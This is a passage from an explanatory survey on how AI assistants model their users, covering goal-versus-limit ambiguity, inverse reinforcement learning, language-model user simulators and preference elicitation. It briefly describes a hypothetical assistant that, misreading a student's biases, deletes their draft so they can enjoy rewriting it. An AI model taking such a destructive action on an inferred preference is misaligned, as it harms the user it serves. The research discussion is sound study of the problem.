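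For the same reason, the list cannot distinguish a goal from a limit. Shaikh may open recipes because he can't concentrate, or because he is taking a break and likes making ice cream. If he would open one in 30% of his writing sessions under either explanation, seeing him open more recipes doesn't change the relative odds of the two. Sending recipes to a colleague is further evidence that he likes ice cream, but only weak evidence that he can't concentrate. The GUM nevertheless became fully confident that the recipes distracted him. A website blocker might help him if he can't concentrate, but it might annoy him if he is taking a break.

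*Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes keeping several explanations of a person's behavior open. In its example, an elderly person hesitates and does not mention their medication to a care robot. The person may believe they have taken it, be unsure, or be avoiding the subject. The robot assigns a confidence to each possibility and asks a tactful question. Gena has not yet tested this conceptual proposal.

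In *Who's Asking For Help?* (2006), Hui and Boutilier had already built a user model that predicts how someone will respond to help. Their assistant suggests words in a text editor. It infers how frustrated the person is and how much they need help, both of which can change from moment to moment. It also infers two fixed traits, how easily the person gets distracted and how much they like to work independently. Rapid clicking is evidence of frustration, and erasing many characters is evidence of needing help. As in Lumière, a pause can mean that the person needs help or is distracted.

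The assistant uses these estimates to predict whether the person will accept a suggestion of a given quality, and it weighs the suggestion's benefit against how disruptive an interruption would be for this particular person. Someone very independent may turn down even a perfect suggestion. Hui and Boutilier fitted a more realistic version of the model to data from 45 people, but they tested the resulting assistant on only four. The results were encouraging, though they call them preliminary.

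### Can a language model play the user?

One reply is that a language model can supply the missing predictions by using the list of sentences to simulate how the person would respond to a possible suggestion. Gumbo already does a little of this when it estimates the probability that someone will find a suggestion useful. Together, the list and the language model would form a generative user model, but its predictions would only be as good as the language model's imitation of people.

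The best evidence on this comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, with an AI agent as the service representative. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The table compares the people with one of these models, GPT-4o.

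| Share of the customer's messages | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people matched each other with a score of 92.7, while the best language model scored 76.0. Most of the general-purpose models were easier for the agent to help than people were. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which gave more information unprompted and complained less.

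Newer language models may do better, but more capable models did not reliably imitate customers more faithfully, except within OpenAI's GPT series. In a small test, instructions based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were also playing a role, so the study does not show how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

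*Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise finds that simulated users are more polite and ask more questions than real users. It concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins.

Models can also learn to play users by training on real conversations. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, assistants look substantially worse with these simulators, which suggests that ordinary simulators are too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, that a simulated user can also make an assistant fail by being confused. Agents in their study did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people, but these simulators scored at most 67.2 for realism, and one of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

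Researchers may not notice when a simulator is biased. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) used three sets of measures to judge a simulator that gave a chosen agent more favourable feedback. None of them detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranking.

These studies mostly concern typical users, but a personal assistant has to predict one particular person, and a description of that person may help. *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 study by Dou, Galley and colleagues cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that simulators given a user profile agreed better with human evaluations. But the description has to override the model's default behavior. A language model playing a forgetful person may still use everything in its context, much as Centaur can recall more digits than people can. And if a simulated user is too agreeable, the assistant will overestimate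 how readily the real user accepts advice, which was the most damaging error in Dieckow and Murena's simulations.

### Predicting the next action

A successor to the GUM learns to predict what a particular person will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used recordings of 20 people's phones over four weeks, with 1.9 million screenshots in total. A language model turned these into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. Their system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight:

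1. It writes down what the person seems to be doing.
2. It uses this text to search its notes on the person's past behaviour.
3. It revises its reasoning in light of these notes and makes a prediction.

For example, after someone opens critical reviews of a research paper, the notes might record that they put off writing and tend to divide work among co-authors. LongNAP then predicts that they will check their experiments and message the co-authors. In training, it makes several predictions, and another language model scores each one from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches what the person did. LongNAP learns from these scores and saves the reasoning behind the best prediction as a new note.

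The researchers trained a separate copy for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. The average score was 0.38. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general language model without this training, scored 0.26 when it was given only the recent actions and 0.27 when it could also use retrieved examples from the person's history. The extra information about the person helped very little, which is evidence against the idea that a list of sentences is enough. But the test used past actions instead of a GUM's statements, and a good summary might be more useful than raw examples.

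Even LongNAP was usually wrong. Only 17% of its predictions scored 0.5 or more, the level at which a prediction is mostly right but may miss details. Among the tenth of cases where it was most confident, 26% reached that level. The same language model scored the predictions in training and testing, so LongNAP may have learned to make predictions that score well with that model without being more accurate. However, when two of the researchers compared predictions themselves, they preferred LongNAP's to those of other methods 79% of the time.

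Shaikh and colleagues also point out that a person who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. LongNAP learns to predict procrastination whether it is a choice or a failure of self-control. Its notes often include reasons, but the researchers leave open whether they are accurate.

### Assistants that keep a record of the user

By 2026, several companies had released assistants that draw on a record of the person's life. On 13 August, OpenAI introduced Computer History for the ChatGPT app on Apple's Mac computers. It logs clicks, typing and switches between apps and turns them into text summaries that ChatGPT can consult, according to *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature Turns Your Mac Clicks and Keystrokes Into ChatGPT Memory* (IBTimes Australia). It is off by default and replaced an earlier preview that used screenshots. Its summaries describe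 what the person did, which is close to the GUM's first step, but a GUM goes on to infer why.

Google's Personal Intelligence also draws inferences from a person's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. In *Google's new AI feature reveals just how much it knows about you*, Dagens describes how a Business Insider reporter tested it by asking for sightseeing ideas for his parents. The assistant suggested museums and gardens because it had inferred from family emails, photos and parking reservations that they had already been on hikes. Apple announced similar features in 2026. According to Kumari's *AI memory explained*, these search messages, emails and photos and make suggestions inside other apps.

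OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in an interview that an assistant able to watch a person's screen and meetings all the time would become useful within six months (Business Standard, *Within 6 months, ChatGPT could watch your screen, record calls*). Demand for personal assistants already seems strong. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, notes that Meta's assistant Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, though he thinks most people have no idea what to do with such tools.

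## When goals and limits cannot be told apart

Shaikh may open ice cream recipes because he can't concentrate or because he enjoys them on a break, and a longer record of his screen might not show which. This kind of ambiguity is the basis of the most serious objection to generative user models. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and reasoning, and that preferring simple explanations does not single out the right one.

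### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a utility function and a planner. The planner turns a utility function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and limits. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Even then, every utility function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because for any utility function there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy.

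Three of the combinations that fit are so artificial that the paper calls them degenerate. In the example from the first section, a tourist picked a nearby gallery over a distant museum and then a nearby museum over a nearby gallery.

| Reasoning | Utility function | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever the tourist does in each situation, 0 for anything else | The tourist never makes mistakes, so there is nothing to improve |
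| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever the tourist does, 0 for anything else | Every choice was the worst one available |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to the tourist |

Reversing both parts of the true combination also gives the same behaviour, with a museum lover who chooses fairly well replaced by a museum hater who tends to choose what they like least. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, exp(β × U) = exp(−β × −U), so someone with β = 1 who values the museum at 2 makes the same choices as someone with β = −1 who values it at −2. Modellers rule out the second person by requiring β to be positive, a sensible assumption about people that the tourist's choices cannot confirm.

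Bayes' rule doesn't help here, because the odds between two explanations that give every action the same probability stay where the prior put them.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for everything the tourist would do has 1,000,000 bits. If a planner and a utility function together fit this behaviour, running one on the other reproduces it, which might take 100 extra bits of code. The pair must therefore have at least 999,900 bits, or it would give a shorter program. Degenerate pairs can be built from the program with little extra code. The perfectly rational one, for example, needs an instruction to give 1 point to any action that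 matches the program's output. If that takes 100 bits, the pair has at most 1,000,100 bits, within 200 bits of the shortest possible.

The reversed combination only adds two minus signs to the true one, so it is about as simple. The true combination is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so any division into goals and biases contains information that the behaviour does not. If every extra bit halves the prior probability, as in the usual simplicity prior, a true combination that is 20 bits longer than a degenerate one starts out about a million times less likely.

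Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The result also requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true combination has the shortest code. But they show that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

Computational rationality derives biases from limited mental machinery instead of adding them freely, so it might help separate a person's goals from their limits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it could in theory provide a prior over planners, but they expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness.

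They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

In a poker game, Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold it. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer learn which she wants, but only if the observer assumes that she plays sensibly.

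### Two tourists who stay nearby

The museum example becomes harder if the tourist may dislike walking. Suppose two tourists both like museums. One never considers distant places. The other considers them but dislikes the walk, which lowers utility by 10 units, so the distant museum is worth 2 − 10 = −8, compared with 0 for the nearby gallery.

With β = 1, the first tourist always picks the gallery, and the second picks it with probability 0.9997. If the assistant starts with even odds, seeing 1,000 gallery choices raises the probability that the tourist never considers distant places to only 58%. Yet if the assistant replaces the gallery with the museum, the first tourist gains 2 and the second loses 8.

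Asking "have you considered the museum?" is far more informative. The tourist who had not considered it accepts 88% of the time, while the one who dislikes walking accepts about three times in 10,000. An acceptance therefore makes it nearly certain that the tourist had not considered the museum, and a refusal raises the probability of "dislikes walking" to 89%. This assumes that the question makes people consider the museum and that they don't accept just to be agreeable.

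De Peuter and Kaski's anchored users refuse places far from their current plan even when the assistant suggests them, so their answers match those of someone who dislikes walking. Offering a free taxi might separate the two explanations, because it removes the walk but leaves the distance from the current plan unchanged. But a person who refuses the taxi may simply want to stay in the neighbourhood, and the modeller can use new evidence only to choose between explanations already listed.

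*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about people who misperceive what happens to them. It studies simulated users who choose between slot machines. Suppose a machine pays out half the time, but the user perceives one loss in five as a win. The machine then seems to the user to pay out 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only which machines the user picks cannot distinguish this user from an unbiased one whose machine really pays out 60% of the time, however long the observer watches. An observer who also sees the payouts can tell the two users apart, so an assistant should record the results of people's actions where it can.

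Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer intervenes. A biased user tends to perceive losses as wins on a machine they already trust. If the observer makes that machine lose every time, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps playing. In the simulations, this intervention distinguished the two kinds of user after 16 forced losses, or after 27 rounds when users could choose freely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 losses far too disruptive for real use, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for people. They also show that the test can fail when the bias does not depend on what the user already believes.

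### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) examine how little a modeller can assume and still recover someone's goals. They begin with a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A model that attributes the delay to impatience for rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

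One alternative is a neural network that learns how a person plans. It takes a map and a utility function and outputs actions. After training, the program holds the network fixed and adjusts the utility function until its actions match the person's.

To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough, because the reversed combination also satisfies it. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's goals in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

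Tests of the method used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a program earned when it planned with the inferred utility function.

| How the network learned to plan | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| From tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started near optimal, then learned biases and goals together | 86.4% |
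| From simulated Boltzmann choosers | 79.7% |
| From simulated perfect planners | 67.0% |
| Learned biases and goals together from scratch | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the impossibility result in practice. The network that learned from scratch predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps 72% of the time, compared with at most 64% for the other networks. Anyone choosing a user model by prediction accuracy would have picked this network, even though its utility functions predicted behaviour well only in combination with its planner and were useless by themselves.

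The other rows support learning biases under weak assumptions, but using a neural network itself reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal demonstrator, exact planning recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

In some real settings, people's goals are known. Reddy and colleagues told their *Lunar Lander* players where to land, then used the flights to learn how beginners misjudge the game. But a bias learned in one task may not carry over to another. Shah and colleagues call such transfer a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks.

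### When biases reveal goals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer models the bias correctly.

One example is a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed enough goes off the road to overtake the car in front. Given four possible sets of preferences, the program typically assigned the true one a probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven.

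Random errors can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is worth 1 or 2 more than the other. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when the difference is 2, so enough choices reveal how strong the preference is.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight types of irrationality on small random decision problems. For seven of them, at least one level of the bias made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

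These benefits depended on knowing the bias. When the program wrongly treated biased users as Boltzmann choosers, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a user takes a small reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the program infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

Chan and colleagues found that a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choices. This result is encouraging for user models with a few well-chosen bias parameters. But it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the program was told which bias to look for and all the users were simulated.

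### How much a small error matters

No user model will match a person exactly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even small errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred goal. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they constructed a person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose inferred goal is badly wrong. In their construction, people with one particular goal are strongly attracted to precisely the actions that the observer happens to see. They consider such a person unlikely.

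Their more hopeful result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the inferred utility parameters ≤ (2 / *c*) × average error of the user model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number *c* describes how sharply the probability of an action changes with the person's utility parameters. If *c* is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the model's error halves this bound.

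The guarantee requires *c* to be above zero, which fails for the tourist who never considers distant places. This tourist picks the nearby gallery however much the distant museum is worth to them, so the choice contains no information about that value. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify the goal. Their result concerns wrong user models and does not address the ambiguity between goals and limits.

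The result was also checked with data from ten real people who played *Lunar Lander*. A network was trained to imitate the whole group, and a program then inferred where the players were trying to land, using user models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The inferred location became more accurate as the user model got closer to the imitation. Some improvement was inevitable, because the imitation was correct by construction. The useful finding is that there were no sudden failures along the way, though it comes from one game and a single model of all ten players.

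This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' warning, because treating a very short-sighted person as a Boltzmann chooser is not a small error. Later theory also makes the answer depend on the kind of error:

- A wrong value of β does little harm by itself. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that it only rescales the inferred utilities, because choices depend on β × U. The ranking of options stays the same, but an assistant that weighs these utilities against the cost of an interruption could still misjudge when to help.
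- The same work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also shows that if a utility function close to the true one explains someone's behaviour, the inferred one works in new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour does.
- If the user model is wrong in other ways, the program may still produce a definite answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this answer need not be the person's actual utility function.

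*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several common user models tolerate. It concludes that eliminating ambiguity and misspecification is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The same problem applies to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about how it believes its world works.

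### What each case assumes

The user models in the earlier sections all avoid the impossibility result by making assumptions, which differ a great deal.

| Case | Assumption that separates goals from limits | Someone it could misread |
|---|---|---|
| Day-trip advice | Refusing places over 500 metres away is a bias | A tourist who dislikes walking |
| Forgetful users in a maze | The assistant knows the goal and how memories fade | Someone who double-checks out of caution |
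| Help with *Lunar Lander* | Players act almost optimally, given their beliefs about the game | A player who knows the physics but reacts slowly |
| Proposals that are hard to check | The burden of checking depends on the size of the change | A programmer who accepts changes without reading them |
| Building in Minecraft | People pursue the blueprint roughly as the recorded players did | A much clumsier player |
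| Profiles from screen activity | A language model's judgement of why people act | A writer who looks at recipes on a break |

Day-trip advice and hard-to-check proposals come closest to the full problem because the assistant has to infer both the user's goals and their limits. Researchers tested these two cases only on simulated users.

The assumptions behind screen profiles are the least explicit. The language model has presumably learned many ordinary human judgements about what people want and when they are making a mistake. These may be the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, but they are harder to inspect than a rule about 500 metres.

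Many of these user models also assume that people stay the same, so a beginner who improves while being observed could appear to have changed their goal.

### What simulated users cannot test

In the day-trip and maze experiments, the simulated users came from the assistant's own user model. Such tests can show whether the computation works and whether behaviour can distinguish the users the model allows, but not whether the model can represent real people.

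The two tourists make the problem concrete. Suppose an assistant treats every refusal to go far as a failure to consider distant places, and adds the museum for everyone. In a simulation where this is always true, each user gains 2. If a fraction *s* of real users dislike walking instead, the average gain is

2 × (1 − *s*) − 8 × *s* = 2 − 10 × *s*

The assistant does harm on average once more than 20% of users dislike walking. It would be almost impossible to identify these users from their earlier choices, which look the same as those of the simulated users.

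Researchers can make simulations harder for the assistant by including users who don't fit any of its hypotheses. De Peuter and Kaski's comparisons with wrongly assumed biases did this in a limited way. But researchers still have to design the simulated users, and real people may differ from the model in ways nobody anticipated. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that AI agents trained without any model of human biases perform poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks.

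Tests with real people are difficult for a different reason, because nobody knows the participants' true utility functions. Chan and colleagues point out that asking participants doesn't solve this, because the researcher then has to assume how biases affect the answers. They also note that researchers can't choose which biases a participant has.

An experiment could get around much of this by assigning the goals and creating some of the limits. Researchers would pay participants to plan day trips, with a bonus for including the kind of place they were told to prefer. One group would lose money for every kilometre walked. The other would lose nothing for walking, but would see distant places only on an easily missed second page. Both groups would tend to choose nearby places, and the researchers would know each group's reason. The assistant would not be told about the bonuses or which group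 a participant was in, so it would have to infer from the participant's behaviour whether to suggest a distant museum.

A good user model should attribute the first group's choices to the cost of walking and the second group's to options they missed. If hiding the second page changed the model's estimate of how much participants like museums, the model would be confusing a limit with a goal. Researchers could also randomise who gets each suggestion, check whether the model predicted the responses, and compare participants' earnings with earnings under an assistant that infers only goals.

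Parts of this experiment have already been done. Hong and colleagues knew where their *Lunar Lander* players were supposed to land, but did not infer individual limits or help anyone. Laidlaw and colleagues gave 16 Minecraft players a blueprint and helped them, which tested their user model on people it had not been built from. They did not use the model to identify anyone's limits.

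## Alternatives: asking for preferences, or helping without inferring goals

An assistant that cannot tell whether a tourist dislikes walking or has overlooked a distant museum could ask. This approach, called preference elicitation, is simpler than building a user model with memory, beliefs and planning. Some researchers go further and train assistants to help without trying to infer a goal.

### Asking which option is better

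When the question is which of two options, A and B, someone prefers, the standard formula for the answer is

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B))

where u is the person's utility function and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the models of advice and proposals. This is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, so if A is better by 2 units, the person picks it 88% of the time. After each answer, the assistant updates its posterior over utility functions.

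Elicitation therefore also relies on a generative model, but one that predicts only the user's answers. The formula predicts which of two day trips a tourist would pick when both are on the screen, but not which places the tourist would think of on their own or whether a reminder would help.

Questions also take time. The 20 topics in the day-trip experiment allowed 2²⁰ sets of interests. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. If every set is equally likely, the assistant needs at least 20 perfect answers to identify the right one. If answers are right only 88% of the time, each provides at most

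1 − H(0.12) = 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits

of information, where H(0.12) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that a 12% error rate leaves. The assistant then needs about 20 / 0.47, or 43, answers, even with ideal questions.

A free choice can reveal more. Choosing one of 100 places to visit could provide up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, although noise and options the person didn't notice reduce this. The person would also have made the choice without being asked.

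But an assistant rarely needs to know everything about someone's tastes. Whether a tourist likes opera doesn't matter in a town without an opera house. If the topics are known in advance, the tourist could tick the ones they like on a list, which would take about a minute and be hard to improve on. Pairwise questions are more useful for people who can recognise a good design but could not fill in the list, but these questions did worse than advice in De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip simulations.

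### Questions that people can answer

A question that is informative in theory can be useless in practice if people can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it picks up plates. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half. But nobody can see the difference between those two speeds, so the answer is close to random.

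Their robot instead asks the question with the largest

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | utility function)

H(answer) measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The average over the utility functions the robot still considers possible measures how unsure the person would be about their own answer. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

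Suppose half of all people like fast robots and half like slow ones. If the two speeds are almost the same, everybody answers at random. The robot and the person are then both uncertain about the answer by 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If each person prefers one speed by 2 units of utility, the person's uncertainty falls to 0.53 bits and the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If they prefer it by 5 units, the gain is 0.94 bits.

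An older method, volume removal, looks for the question that is expected to eliminate the most candidate utility functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under this method. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find these top-scoring questions.

People can also say that two options are about equal. A parameter δ sets how large a difference has to be before someone notices it. With δ = 1 and a true difference of 2, the person picks the better option 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% of the time and picks the worse one 5% of the time. Without the "about equal" option, they would pick the worse one 12% of the time. In the simulations, offering this option consistently reduced mistakes.

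The robot stops asking questions when the burden of even the best remaining one would outweigh the value of its information. The rule assigns value to all information about the utility function, even information that wouldn't change what the robot does. De Peuter and Kaski's planner is better in this respect, because it assigns value to a response only for the better suggestions that follow.

Fifteen people tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 tested it on a real robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. However, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features that mattered, to keep their answers consistent.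 People who are still working out what they want may answer less consistently.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of how people answer. Other user models have the same weakness, though this method makes fewer assumptions that could be wrong.

### What a question changes

Pairwise questions can resolve some ambiguities that watching a person cannot. Like the earlier question "have you considered the museum?", asking a tourist to choose between the nearby gallery and the distant museum brings both places to the tourist's attention, so after one answer the assistant can be fairly sure whether to suggest the museum.

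The assistant still doesn't know whether the tourist overlooks distant places when planning alone. The formula has no parameter for that habit, so the assistant can't apply what it learns about one distant place to another and would have to ask about each separately.

People's answers can also conflict with their actions. Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up in the doughnut shop, would probably have said "the café" if someone had asked her at home. That answer shows what she wants on reflection better than her actions do, but it is less useful for predicting what she will do when she passes the shop. An assistant needs both kinds of evidence to warn her in time.

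The table compares pairwise and open questions with the user models of the earlier sections.

| | Pairwise questions | Open questions | Generative user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Answers about chosen pairs | Answers in the person's own words | Actions during the task and responses to help |
| Effort for the person | One judgement per question | Putting wishes into words | Little beyond the task itself |
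| Changing goals | The assistant has to ask again | The person can announce a change | Most models assume fixed goals |
| Limits | Usually only noise in the answers | Only those the person is aware of | Those the modeller included |
| Reactions to help | No prediction | Only what the person can foresee | A prediction, which may be wrong |

### A more realistic model of answers

Real choices break Luce's axiom, which the Boltzmann rule satisfies, because adding an option can change the odds between the others. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical choice between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. At first, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, 40% choose London with coffee.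 The Boltzmann rule cannot produce this increase, because under it a new option can only take people away from the existing ones.

Their user model explains the shift with computational rationality. It assumes that people have only a rough sense of how good each option is, so they also compare the options feature by feature, again with some errors. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which suggests it is a good trip, while no similar comparison favors Paris. People then choose the option that seems best given all this evidence, and their underlying tastes stay the same throughout.

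Calculating these choices exactly would take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They also built an extended version that learns from data how the available features change the weight people give to each one.

They tested both versions on recorded choices by real people. The extended version reduced prediction error by 4% to 6% compared with the Boltzmann rule when people chose between hotels, voting districts or rental properties. For a fourth data set, on cars, an existing method made the best predictions.

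The inferred utilities improved much more. In the voting-district data, people had said which of two districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues inferred a utility function from the pairwise answers and measured how well its rankings agreed with the groups' rankings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Boltzmann rule scored 0.16 and the basic version of the new model scored 0.62, which means they ordered about 58% and 81% of district pairs as the groups did. Yet the new model predicted the pairwise answers only about 2% better. In the road-crossing and highway studies, by contrast, a better model of planning improved predictions but hardly changed the inferred goals.

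This success depended partly on assumptions that did not come from the data. De Peuter and colleagues had to use their knowledge of the model to favour plausible settings for how people choose, a step they call essential for getting utilities that matched the rankings. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer cannot do without normative assumptions of this kind.

The researchers replayed the recorded rental choices of 75 people to imitate a live session. For each person, the program selected 25 informative questions and looked up the answers. From the first answer onward, both new versions predicted the person's remaining choices better than the alternatives did.

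The researchers also used the method to recommend designs for car crash structures and water drainage networks, and the recommendations were good after about ten questions. The designers in these tests were simulated, and they followed the same model of choice that the program used to interpret their answers.

### Open questions

The best argument for asking people about their preferences is that they can check what the assistant has recorded. A tourist who sees "prefers museums" on a list can correct it, but few people could inspect a thousand weighted particles and notice that the assistant has classed them as anchored. Language models strengthen the case because they can ask open questions. A tourist asked why they skipped the museum might say that their knee hurts and the children only like dinosaurs, which explains the refusal and adds a goal. An answer can also supply a reason that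 no modeller had listed, which a particle filter could never find.

An open question works only if the person knows the answer, and people are mostly unaware of their biases. The assistant also has to ask at the right time. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic requests about writing, education and personal advice to test two methods of training language models to clarify what people want. A model trained with CollabLLM often gave a complete, polished answer before the person had made the important decisions, while one trained with STaR-GATE tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions. The tests were qualitative, so they don't show how common these problems are.

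Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant should minimise

expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of asking

where λ sets how much the system's designer cares about bothering people. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant has misunderstood a request, and a misunderstanding would cost the person 30 minutes. The expected cost is 6 minutes, so with λ = 1, a question that takes one minute and settles the matter is well worth asking. Once the chance of a misunderstanding is down to 2%, the expected cost is 36 seconds, and the assistant should get on with the task.

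Estimating how bad a wrong response would be is the hard part. Someone who asks for the solution to a maths problem may be an engineer who needs the result or a student who needs to learn the method, and the student may be happy with an answer that teaches them nothing.

### Goals that form during the work

Jo and colleagues object more fundamentally that asking questions and inferring goals both usually assume that the person already has a goal. They argue that people often start with an abstract idea and discover what they want by working on it. The paper's title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and it floods the room. In their version, a person asks for an essay before deciding what to argue, and the assistant decides for them. The person may then spend a long time revising, or stay attached to a draft they would not have chosen.

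In research by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), cited in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Asking people to state their goals may therefore produce an incomplete answer, even if they are honest. Inferring goals from what people do is also difficult because, as Molinaro and colleagues point out, documents and messages are evidence of what someone has done, while a goal concerns what they want to happen next.

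A crude way for a user model to allow for changing goals is to assume that each hypothetical person has, for example, a 5% chance of changing their taste at every step. The probability that a taste has stayed the same for 20 steps is then 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the assistant gives old answers much less weight. This would stop the assistant from treating a designer with a new idea as inconsistent, but it would not help the designer come up with the idea.

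For that, Jo and colleagues suggest matching the help to the person's stage in the task. Early in a writing task, the assistant might offer several ways to frame the story or ask what the main point is. Once the person has an outline, it might write a draft. The assistant would have to infer the stage from what the person has produced and how vague their requests are, which again requires a user model. Jo and colleagues have not built this system. They also concede that people often want quick answers with little effort, and that an assistant that makes them reflect could be paternalistic.

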